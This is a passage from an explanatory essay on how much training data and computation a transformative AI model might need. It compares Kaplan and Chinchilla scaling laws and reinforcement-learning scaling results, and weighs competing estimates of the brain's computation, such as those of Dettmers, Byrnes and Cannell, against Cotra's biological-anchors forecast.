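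The formulas gave two different relationships between model size and data. One gave the amount of data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the particular examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. This amount grew as P^0.74, so a model eight times larger needed about five times as much data. The other gave the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens, so data grows only as P^0.37.

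Cotra's 0.8 is close to the first answer. Theoretical results often imply that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, which is a reason to choose a slightly higher exponent. AI companies followed the second answer. By early 2022 they had trained several models with 175 to 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each.

### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that these models were much too large for the amount of data used to train them. They trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide computation between parameters and training tokens, and all three showed that the two should grow at about the same rate. At the scales they studied, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

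Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. In the earlier experiments, researchers used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length, and measured the models partway through. The learning rate was still too high at those points, so the models looked worse than they would have if the schedule had ended there. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, and contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than data. The earlier models were also smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

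DeepMind then tested the prediction on a large model. Its model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the new law, a model about a quarter of the size, trained on over four times the data, would perform better for the same computation. DeepMind trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, but it is only one comparison at that scale.

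In the fitted formula, the loss is a fixed minimum plus two terms, one that shrinks as parameters increase and one that shrinks as data increases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of data to parameters from this formula and shows that it doesn't change with the compute budget if the two terms shrink at the same rate. If the rates differed, the ratio would drift steadily as models grew, but in practice they are close, so it stays roughly constant.

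### The new law at brain scale

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3e14 parameters needs 6e15 tokens. Each token takes about six FLOP per parameter in training, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. The total is 6 × 3e14 × 6e15, or about 1e31 FLOP.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Scaling it up about 1,700 times, to 3e14 parameters, is the easiest way to see the effect of the exponent.

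| Growth of data with parameters | Source of the exponent | Data for 3e14 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| P^0.37 | Kaplan and colleagues, fixed budget | 5e12 |
| P^0.74 | Kaplan and colleagues, avoiding overfitting | 7e13 |
| P^0.8 | Cotra | 1.2e14 |
| P^1 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 5e14 |

The third row is close to the 1e14 data points that Cotra's stated medians imply, which may be a coincidence. Replacing her exponent with the one in the last row raises the requirement about fourfold. The starting point also changes, because Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a GPT-3-sized model should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what OpenAI used. Correcting the starting point as well raises the last row from 5e14 to 6e15.

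With K at 1,700, Cotra's formula gives 1.7 trillion data points for a model of GPT-3's size, which is more than five times what OpenAI used and about half of what the 2022 law recommends. At 3e14 parameters, the gap with the 2022 law grows to a factor of nine. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she acknowledged that data should grow in proportion to parameters, not as their 0.8 power. Because she takes the parameter count from the brain, this correction increases the computation needed for training and makes her forecast later, even though the 2022 law lets developers get better results from the same computation.

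The figure of 1e31 FLOP happens to match Cotra's stated median for the short horizon, but the two calculations differ in almost every part. The language-model calculation uses nine times as many data points as her formula gives when worked by hand. Each of its data points, however, is a single token, which requires about 1.8e15 FLOP. A data point at the middle of the short range lasts 32 subjective seconds and requires 3.2e17 FLOP, about 180 times as much. Training a brain-sized model on 6e15 data points of that length would take about 2e33 FLOP.

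A brain-sized model, with 3e14 parameters, is far outside the range Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the law. It has nearly 19,000 times as many parameters as the largest models in that range, which had 16 billion. It also has 30 times as many as the largest model for which they list a recommendation, which has 10 trillion parameters and needs 216 trillion tokens and 1.3e28 FLOP. Over such a distance, small differences in slope lead to larger differences in the data estimate. Their second method has data growing slightly faster than parameters, which would add about 40 percent to the data needed when extrapolating from Chinchilla to 3e14 parameters. The third has data growing faster still, which would multiply the data needed by about four. They also saw signs that their straight-line fits overestimate the best model size at large compute budgets.

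Better data may reduce the amount needed for training. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the 2022 results, notes that other researchers also found parameters and tokens growing at similar rates, but that one group found the best ratio of tokens to parameters to be lower for higher-quality data. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* argues that the ratio describes one kind of network learning from unsorted internet text, whereas people surpassed the models of the time after only a few billion tokens' worth of language.

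Another commenter there asks where the data would come from. One estimate at the time was that 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available for training, and 6e15 is about 1,900 times that. Developers can also use video, audio and human feedback, and if data runs short they can accept a less efficient split of computation between model size and data. The estimated cost of training is still based on the assumption that the data exists, and the formula has no term for obtaining it.

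### Training past 20 tokens per parameter

Twenty tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of training computation, but developers also pay to run the model afterwards. If millions of people use a model, making it smaller and training it on more data can save more in running costs than it adds in training costs. Many developers have therefore moved from well below 20 tokens per parameter to above it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at between one and two tokens per parameter, and explains that developers train some models far past 20 to make them small and cheap to run.

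In the fitted formula for the loss, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* uses an exponent of about 0.35 for both parameters and data. With that value, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss as the optimal model if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens, or 100 per parameter, which takes only about 25 percent more computation. A model a quarter of the optimal size needs 16 times as many tokens, or about 1,300 per parameter, and four times the computation. Below about a seventh of the optimal size, no amount of data is enough, because having too few parameters adds more loss than the optimal model's limits on parameters and data add together.

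If a model with 3e14 parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, could do the required work, the same formula suggests that a model trained on many more tokens per parameter could do it with perhaps 4e13 to 1.5e14 parameters. That reduction is useful but small compared with an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude. Cotra's method doesn't allow for it because the parameter count is fixed. At 100 tokens per parameter, her model would need five times as much computation to train, or about 5e31 FLOP.

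### Does data grow in proportion to the horizon?

Language models get feedback on every token, so scaling laws fitted to them can't show what happens when feedback comes late. Reinforcement learning is a better test, because the model acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) looked for similar laws in this setting and discussed what the results meant for Cotra's framework.

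Hilton and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. Game scores don't improve as smoothly as loss does. In StarPilot, a shooting game, it takes some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20. So they measured a model's performance by the least training computation that a model of any size in the same family would need to reach the same score. On that measure, performance followed a smooth law in model size and experience, much like the law for language.

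This supports Cotra's use of one type of formula for both kinds of training, but does not settle the exponent. The best model size grew as training computation raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the task. For language, the exponent is 0.5 in the Chinchilla results and 0.73 in the earlier ones. Hilton and colleagues did not trust their exact values, partly because they had taken measurements partway through each run, a method also used in the earlier language experiments. They thought a careful measurement might give 0.5 everywhere. Cotra's forecast extrapolates so far that it depends heavily on the exponent.

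The amount of training at a given size varied much more. For models of the same size, Dota 2 required about 2,000 times as much training as the simplest version of the digit task. Differences in horizon are one plausible reason, and the digit task let the team test this directly.

In that task, the network sees a digit, names it and is immediately told whether it was right. No guess affects any later digit. Hilton and colleagues lengthened the horizon artificially by having the training program credit each reward to earlier guesses as well as to the one that earned it. They varied this horizon from 1 step to 256. The earlier guesses had nothing to do with the reward, so the extra credit is noise, and the program needs more examples to average it out.

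Their theory predicted that the amount of experience needed would be the sum of two parts. One part depends on the task but not on the horizon. The other comes from crediting the wrong guesses and grows in proportion to the horizon. They then measured how much experience networks needed to label 99 percent of the digits correctly. The results followed this pattern closely, though less well for short horizons and large models. At the shortest horizons, the experience needed fell as the horizon grew, which they suspected was a problem with their training settings.

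Cotra's formula has only the proportional part, so a horizon a thousand times longer always requires a thousand times more experience. Adding a fixed part can greatly reduce that ratio. Suppose the fixed part equals the experience that the proportional part requires at a horizon of 10,000 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 1,000 then raises the total by only 10 percent, while lengthening it from a million steps to a billion raises it by a factor of 990. The gap between short and medium horizons could therefore be much smaller than Cotra assumed, even if the gap between medium and long is about right. Hilton and colleagues did not know whether the fixed part becomes negligible in any realistic task.

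They also varied only how far back the training program assigns credit, while Cotra's effective horizon is meant to include everything that makes feedback less informative, such as noise and rare rewards. Those other factors could raise the requirement again. The digit task also involves no exploration, whereas a model judged once per subjective year would have to discover a good course of action before it could be rewarded for it.

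Hilton and colleagues extrapolated their results to an infinitely large network, which would learn from the least experience. They estimated that it would still need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota 2 as a person to reach the same level. In StarPilot the factor was about 10,000, though people start out already knowing how to see. All these networks started from random parameters, and the team expected a smaller gap for models that had first learned from other data. Cotra thought that learning to learn efficiently might require training with years-long horizons. If the team is right, some of that ability could come from short-horizon training, which takes less computation.

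## The case that a brain-sized or larger network is needed

Some researchers think Cotra's estimate of model size is too low, while others think it is about right and that a much smaller model would not be enough. They argue that the brain uses so much energy that it would not have persisted through evolution unless it was needed, and that a biological neuron does far more computation than an artificial one.

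### The cost of a large brain

In a blog post, the machine learning researcher Dettmers (2015) points out that animals have almost exactly as many neurons as they can feed. People can feed so many only because they learned to cook, which lets them get more energy from their food. Dettmers concludes that natural selection must have heavily optimised the brain. An animal with a smaller brain that worked as well would have needed less food and had an advantage.

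One reader of Cotra's draft used this kind of reasoning to set a minimum number of parameters, and as a result came to agree with her choice of model size. The brain has up to 1e15 synapses, so it probably does some important things that a much smaller network couldn't do as well. A machine might need fewer connections because its parts don't misfire or die at random and it can use more energy than a brain gets from food. If these biological constraints account for no more than a factor of 100, some human tasks need at least 1e13 parameters.

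That minimum is one-thirtieth of Cotra's central estimate of 3e14. The factor of 100 is a guess, and the minimum applies to a transformative model only if the model has to do one of those tasks. Evolution might have kept many of the synapses for controlling a body or finding food.

Scaling laws give the argument some support. The formula fitted to language models implies that a network whose size and data are in balance can't be matched by one less than about a seventh its size. If the formula applies to brains, and the brain's synapses and experience are similarly in balance, a network that matches the brain can't be much smaller than it.

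However, the brain may have far more synapses than it can make full use of with the experience it gets. This depends on what counts as a data point, which nobody knows. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 1e9 seconds. If each second is one data point, there are a million synapses for every data point. If each bit from the senses is a data point, at a commonly quoted rate of 1e7 bits per second, there are ten data points for every synapse.

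Suppose a brain with 1e15 synapses gets only enough experience to train a network of 1e12 parameters. By the same formula, a network of about 6e12 parameters would perform equally well if it had the right amount of data for its size. The extra synapses would still help an animal, which has to learn what it can in one lifetime, but an engineer with plenty of data could do without almost all of them.

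In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo also denies that the brain's efficiency shows that AI is hard to engineer. He argues that evolution typically produces complex, efficient designs even when a simple, inefficient one would work almost as well for human purposes. This is a good reason not to assume that engineers must match the brain's design, but it doesn't show that their models can be small, since an inefficient design might well need more parameters than the brain has synapses.

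Dettmers considers a similar objection, that aeroplanes fly without copying the details of a bird. He agrees that AI needn't copy every detail of the brain, but asks how anyone can tell which details to leave out.

### Counting more than synapses

In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose building a trained network permanently into a physical object, such as a block of glass whose internal structure encodes the parameters and performs the computation as light passes through it. Such hardware might hold 1e15 or even 1e18 parameters, so they ask whether anyone would need a model that large, or whether about 1e12 parameters, which they give as the size of today's largest models, can be enough.

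Proponents of a brain-sized or larger network start from the brain's roughly 1e14 synapses. They add that biological neurons behave in much more complex ways than the artificial neurons in current models. They don't claim to know how many parameters human-level intelligence requires, but they think it is reasonable to suppose that it may take 1e15, or perhaps 1e18 or 1e21.

The figures of 1e15 and 1e21 required parameters were not calculated. If the brain has 1e14 synapses, 1e15 parameters would mean ten per synapse, and 1e21 would mean ten million. The difference matters greatly in practice. Wright and colleagues estimate that reading 1e18 parameters from memory just once, at a trillion bits per second, would take 90 days. They also expect people to find uses for very large models if the hardware becomes affordable, but this prediction about demand doesn't show that human-level abilities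 require such models.

### How large a network it takes to imitate one neuron

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how far a biological neuron differs from this by measuring how large an artificial network must be to imitate one. They used a detailed computer simulation of a neuron, which let them control every input and record the output exactly. Researchers can't yet do this with a living cell in a working brain.

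The first neuron tested was a standard simplified model that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit, meaning one artificial neuron between input and output, predicted the model neuron's spikes to the millisecond.

They then simulated a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation included both the cell's dendrites, which are the branches that receive most of its inputs, and the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the dendrites and trained networks to predict the cell's voltage and whether it would fire in each millisecond.

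Fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, did not fit well at any width or depth the team tried. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each did fit well. This kind of network applies the same filters to the recent inputs at every moment. It accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage and scored 0.9911 at predicting spikes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, it would rate the one with the spike as more likely to contain a spike 99 percent of the time.

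Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that respond to a chemical signal from another neuron. The strength of their response also depends on the local voltage, which is affected by neighbouring synapses. Their effect lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the cell can combine inputs that arrive at different times. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did about as well as the seven-layer network had done with the receptors present. A single hidden unit was not enough, so other features of the cell also contribute to its complexity.

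In a separate test, they simulated one dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses and found that four hidden units could imitate it. One of the four responded most strongly when the synapses fired in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. So even a single branch can detect the order of its inputs, which an artificial neuron that only adds its current inputs can't do.

The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the network needs five to eight layers and that it also worked well on inputs very different from its training data. A 2003 study by Poirazi and Mel, described in the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, supports the general finding, since they needed a network of at least two layers to predict a pyramidal neuron's output.

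Human neurons may be more complex still. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a simulated human neuron can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes (local electrical events in the dendrites) at once, while a comparable rat neuron can produce 14.

### From one neuron to the whole brain

*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters, a figure taken from the network's source code. If each parameter is used in two FLOP every millisecond, imitating one neuron takes about 1.8e10 FLOP/s, and imitating 1e11 neurons takes about 2e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates that this and similar deep-network models need 1e7 to 1e10 FLOP/s per cell, or up to 1e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons.

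This is about a million times Cotra's starting estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s. If she had started from 1e21 FLOP/s and changed nothing else, her model would have had 3e20 parameters and taken about 6e10 times as much computation to train.

But Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, because they may have missed a smaller one that does as well. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the accuracy of their networks had almost stopped improving by four layers. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) then introduced a much smaller model, an artificial neuron designed to keep several memories that fade at different rates. One version fitted the same kind of simulated cell with only a few thousand parameters. Running it every millisecond for 1e11 neurons would take very roughly 1e18 FLOP/s, about a thousand times less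 than the seven-layer network.

The calculation also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Dettmers notes that 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which are tiny and have about four dendrites and 15 synaptic inputs each. Leaving them out would cut the total by more than half, but this correction is small compared with the thousandfold one.

The number of parameters rises much less than the computation. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that learning in a real neuron corresponds to changing only the input connections of the network that imitates it, while the deeper layers represent the fixed behaviour of that type of cell. If so, many neurons of the same type could share those layers, and a network imitating the brain wouldn't need 9.2 million separate parameters for each neuron.

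Giving every neuron its own internal parameters might not raise the brain's total parameter count much. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) adds the parameters for a neuron's internal complexity to those for its connections, then multiplies the sum by the number of neurons. A human neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so adding a few thousand internal parameters to each neuron would increase the brain's total by less than a factor of ten. Complex neurons are therefore a much better argument for raising Cotra's computation figure than for raising her parameter count to 1e18 or 1e21. Her method can't raise one without the other, because it assumes a fixed ratio between them.

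A network that imitates a neuron also has to reproduce behaviour that may not matter to the brain's work. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the neuroscience centre where Beniaguev and colleagues worked, leaves to future research the question of which of the neuron's computational abilities the brain actually uses. Carlsmith cites a simpler model, with one nonlinear step for the whole dendritic tree, that predicted the voltage of a different simulated pyramidal cell with over 90 percent accuracy. Nobody knows whether the remaining accuracy matters, because the job of a given neuron is unknown in most parts of the brain.

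### Dettmers's count and Byrnes's reply

Dettmers reached almost the same figure, 1e21 FLOP/s, five years before the study by Beniaguev and colleagues, and by a different route. He modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network because its dendrites combine signals across space and time. His calculation is:

8.6e10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075e21

The brain has 8.6e10 neurons, and the model updates each of them 200 times a second. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses and 50 dendrites with five branches each, and every update uses the last five states of all of these.

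Dettmers called the result a lower bound. It leaves out much of the chemistry inside the cell, including signals between proteins and changes in which genes are active. It also leaves out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. He thought it unlikely that machines would overtake people this century, and considered it arrogant to expect algorithms better than the brain's when researchers didn't yet know how the brain learns.

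Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* that the formula requires a separate operation for every combination of a synapse and a branch, even though most of the synapses aren't on that branch. A program could add up the activity on each branch and pass on only the result. That takes about 10,000 plus 250 operations, whereas Dettmers multiplies the two numbers and gets 2.5 million.

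Byrnes makes a similar point about time. Dettmers uses 25 combinations of past states, but a program can keep a running record of the neuron's condition and update it at each step. Most synapses are also inactive at any given moment, which reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Altogether, Byrnes estimates that Dettmers's figure is about 50,000 times too high.

Dividing 1e21 by 50,000 gives 2e16 FLOP/s, but Byrnes asks readers not to treat this as his estimate of the brain's computation. He was only showing that the higher figure doesn't follow from Dettmers's account of how neurons work. In a note added in December 2025, he withdrew many details from the opening of his post but said he was more confident than ever in this part. His objection is convincing, and it requires only doing the same calculation without redundant steps, not finding better algorithms than the brain's.

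The chemistry that Dettmers left out could still add to the total. Byrnes replies that a complicated biological mechanism may do something simple. He gives the example of the intricate circuits of neurons that produce rhythms, which neuroscientists have struggled to understand for generations, although a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. He also compares neurons to transistors, which are extremely complicated to model in full physical detail, though little of that detail matters for computing.

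A reader of Byrnes's post *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* adds that simulating a brain gives only an upper bound, whereas Dettmers needs a lower bound to show that AI is out of reach. Another reader thinks the analysis makes more sense for whole brain emulation, which aims to copy a particular brain.

### A high estimate with wide margins

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) also use a high estimate of the brain's computing power, 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. They estimate the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, a more demanding standard than Cotra's.

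They capped the cost of running such an AI at $25 per hour for the equivalent of one person's work. They judged 2023 computer hardware to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient and energy-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years. They gave a 16 percent chance of getting below $25 an hour by 2043, assuming that researchers had already found suitable algorithms and a fast enough way to train the AI. After multiplying this by their probabilities for the other necessary steps, they got an overall chance of 0.4 percent.

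Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80 percent chance that the computation an AI needs is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. They write that an AI might need much less than the brain because engineers face fewer design constraints than evolution did, or much more because early versions of a technology tend to be poor and computer chips have constraints of their own.

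Four orders of magnitude below 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s is 1e16 to 1e17, so Cotra's central figure of 1e16 is at the very bottom of their range. If they had started from her estimate of 1e15 for the brain and kept the same margins, their range would have been 1e11 to 1e19, with 1e16 near the middle. Their disagreement with Cotra about how much computation an AI needs therefore comes almost entirely from their different estimates for the brain.

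## The case that much smaller models are enough

Byrnes, who found Dettmers's figure for the brain about 50,000 times too high, thinks a gaming PC could probably do what a brain does. In January 2023 he gave a 75 percent chance that one PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card, could run at human speed an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that researchers would have had about three years to make such an AI efficient after learning how to build it.

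### From synapses to a gaming PC

Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what the AI needs. He starts from Carlsmith's estimate that the brain's synapses together carry 1e13 to 1e15 spikes a second. He lowers the top of this range to 1e14 because he thinks that the brain has closer to 1e14 synapses than 1e15, and that a typical synapse carries one spike every ten seconds rather than one every second.

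Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for each spike that crosses a synapse. Byrnes uses 1, because he finds it plausible that the dendrites of a pyramidal cell mostly combine their inputs with simple logical rules, such as firing only if two groups of synapses are both active. That gives at most 1e14 FLOP/s for the brain. An RTX 4090 graphics card can perform 8.3e13 FLOP/s.

Byrnes considers 1e14 very conservative. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, which takes far longer. Simulating neurons is like simulating the calculator, so a program that runs the brain's learning method directly should need much less computation. Byrnes guesses that the saving is a factor of about 100, though he doesn't justify the number and his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

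Byrnes's upper bound is a hundredth of Cotra's 1e16. At her 30 FLOP per parameter, the model would have about 3e12 parameters, and training it would take about 4,000 times less computation by her formula. Cotra started from 1e15 and multiplied it by ten to adjust for the crude methods of 2020, so only a factor of ten in the gap comes from a different view of the brain. Byrnes makes no such adjustment because he has in mind a mature program that uses ideas nobody has had yet.

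The two estimates could therefore both be right. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median of 3e17 FLOP/s for running a human-level AI, 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. Byrnes suggests part of the gap comes from Metaculus using an easier test, which a very large language model might pass by brute force. Cotra's transformative model doesn't have to match von Neumann either, so the first one could be large and inefficient even if a much smaller one is possible. Byrnes's main reservation is that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with size.

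In 2018, Christiano gave a different reason to expect small models. He said that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. Byrnes checked this and found it plausible, since a strong chess network probably has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought a brain only as clever as a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, might conceivably beat people at both. But he added that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, and that nobody knows how much better.

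One reader objected that memory speed would limit a graphics card long before arithmetic speed did, because the card has to fetch each synapse's value from memory to use it. At roughly one byte per operation, a network doing 1e14 operations a second needs 1e14 bytes a second, while an RTX 4090 can fetch about 1e12, so the reader concluded that it would take 100 cards. Byrnes replied that the brain's knowledge would compress into far fewer numbers than it has synapses. He first estimated that this knowledge would fit in about 10 gigabytes or less, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the 16 he had assumed the PC could hold, but he kept his 75 percent figure.

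### Training computation instead of size

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, commented on a draft of Byrnes's estimate. He thought that training such an AI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, again because of memory. In 2022 he had proposed that the best predictor of a network's ability is the total computation used to train it:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations the network performs in each step, and T is the number of steps in its training. For an animal, training is the time it takes to mature. Cannell assumed that a brain takes 100 steps a second and uses each synapse once per step, so a honeybee with 1e9 synapses that matures in 1e6 seconds performs 1e17 operations in that time. These are some of his figures.

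| System | Synapses or parameters | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1e9 | 1e17 |
| Lizard | 1e10 | 1e19 |
| Cat | 1.2e12 | 2e21 |
| Raven | 2e12 | 2e22 |
| GPT-3 | 1.7e11 | 3e23 |
| Chinchilla | 7e10 | 6e23 |
| Human at 30 | 2e14 | 1e25 |

Cannell thinks the abilities of GPT-3 and Chinchilla match their training computation better than their size. The two models fall between a lizard and a cat in size, but above a raven and within a factor of 20 to 30 of a person in training computation. He argues that halving a network's size and training it for twice as long makes little difference.

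Suppose that training a network with human abilities takes the 1e25 operations in the last row, and that its developer follows the Chinchilla law of 20 tokens per parameter. The network would have about 3e11 parameters, a thousandth of Cotra's estimate of 3e14, and would train on 6e12 tokens.

Cannell's figure for people is uncertain by a factor of 100. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses, he estimates that a brain performs about 1e14 operations a second, or 1e23 in thirty years. He then multiplies by 100 because artificial networks usually compute every connection, whether or not it is active. Without that step, the same calculation gives only 3e10 parameters.

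More training can make up for a smaller network only within limits. According to the formula fitted to language models, a network below about a seventh of the best size can't match one of that size, however much it trains. So Cannell's rule is roughly right for networks near the best size for their training, but it doesn't mean that a network of any size is enough.

The other weakness is the measure of ability. Cannell asks readers to imagine a committee of experts ranking animals and AI systems by intelligence, but he supplies the ranking himself. He placed VPT, an OpenAI system that learned the video game Minecraft partly from 70,000 hours of video, somewhere between a cat and a raven. He first wrote that it played as well as expert humans. An organiser of a Minecraft contest for AI called this wildly false, and Cannell narrowed the claim to making diamond tools. Another reader pointed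 out that Google's language model PaLM had used 2.6e24 FLOP in training and seemed far below human level. Cannell answered that his rule predicts only a correlation. That is a fair defence, but it makes the rule a poor basis for estimating an exact model size.

### Is the brain too large for its data?

If the human brain is far larger than it needs to be, there must be some reason it evolved to that size. A commenter discussing the Chinchilla law suggested that an animal can't get more data without living longer or taking in information faster, so a bigger brain may have been the easier option. In reply, Cannell warned against inferring much from that law, although he has also used it to argue that the human brain is already too large for a lifetime's data. He also points out that elephants and whales could carry much larger brains but evolved roughly as many neurons and synapses as people.

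His 2022 figures don't show this shortage. He estimates that the brain can store about 1e15 bits and that the senses deliver about 1e16 bits by age 30, and he presents a rough match between capacity and data as normal for both brains and artificial networks. The shortage appears only if most of the sensory data doesn't count. For example, he estimates that the language a person hears and reads by age 30 comes to about 6e10 bits.

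There is a good case for discounting sensory data. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that most sensory input is repetitive and predictable, as when someone sits looking at a screen, and that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. If the quantity of raw sensory data mattered as much as Cannell's match implies, losing a major sense should do more damage to this ability. But another reader of Cannell's argument doubted that a law fitted to language models applies to neurons at all, and nobody has tested whether it does.

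### Knowledge in a hundredth of the connections

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, had spent decades trying to improve AI by making it more like the brain. He explained what changed his mind in Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). He said systems like ChatGPT have about a trillion connection strengths, while a brain has about 100 trillion, yet the systems know thousands of times more than any person. He took this as a strong sign that they have "a better way of getting information into the connections".

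Hinton's numbers are impressions, and they vary. In the same month, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person. If a model with a hundredth of the brain's connections knows hundreds of times as much as a person, it stores tens of thousands of times as much per connection. If it knows thousands of times as much, that ratio rises to hundreds of thousands. Hinton didn't say how he would measure what a person or a model knows.

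The learning method Hinton has in mind is backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters with a backward pass. On StarTalk (2026), a science talk show, he said that backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of knowledge into few connections. This time he added that models get thousands of times more experience than people do. A person lives for two or three billion seconds and has 100 trillion connections, so the brain has to learn as much as possible from each experience. He gave this difference as one reason the brain might not use backpropagation.

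The later version supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew in 2023. We would expect a model that has read thousands of times more than a person to know more, even if its learning method were no better. But a trillion parameters can evidently hold more facts than a person knows, so a transformative model doesn't need 3e14 parameters to store a human amount of knowledge. It may still need that many for reasoning or for learning a new job.

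*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists other signs that brains have spare capacity. Children can lose a large part of the brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well. Chimpanzees often seem to rival some people in ingenuity, with brains less than a third the size of a human's. It also notes that engineers can shrink a network like GPT-3 by orders of magnitude after training it.

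### Fewer parameters for the same score

Language models have also been getting smaller for a given level of performance. In 2024 Xiao and colleagues proposed a "densing law" to describe this trend. They trained small reference models and used them to estimate how test scores rise with size. A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its capability density is its effective size divided by its actual size. A model with 3 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of two.

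Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 openly available language models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density reached so far doubled about every three months, which means the number of parameters needed for a given score halved in that time. Cotra had expected the computation needed for training to halve every two to three years.

The two rates measure different things. A developer can raise a small model's density by training it on much more text, which makes the model less expensive to run but more expensive to train. The densing law also doesn't show how large a model must be to do something that no model has done. Sixteen halvings, or four years at this rate, would reduce Cotra's 3e14 parameters to under 5 billion, but the data don't show that 3e14 was the right starting point or that the trend can continue that long.

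Test scores may also exaggerate the gain. Questions from well-known tests, or close copies of them, often end up in training data, and a small model that has seen them will look more capable for its size than it is. Models of a given size have not improved comparably at recalling rare facts, which suggests that better training reduces the number of parameters needed for reasoning and common knowledge much more than the number needed for obscure information.

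### Learning from little data

Supporters of small models still have to explain why people learn so much from so little training. Byrnes illustrates the gap by comparing the computation used for training with the computation used for work. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. Karnofsky put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference except that the algorithms differ. By his figures, twenty years of a brain's computation comes to about 6e22 FLOP, a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

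Size may be part of the explanation, because larger networks usually improve more from each example. Cannell accepts this, though it complicates his argument. He thinks a small network with long training can match a large one on what both have learned, but the large one will learn new things faster and is therefore more intelligent in the sense that matters.

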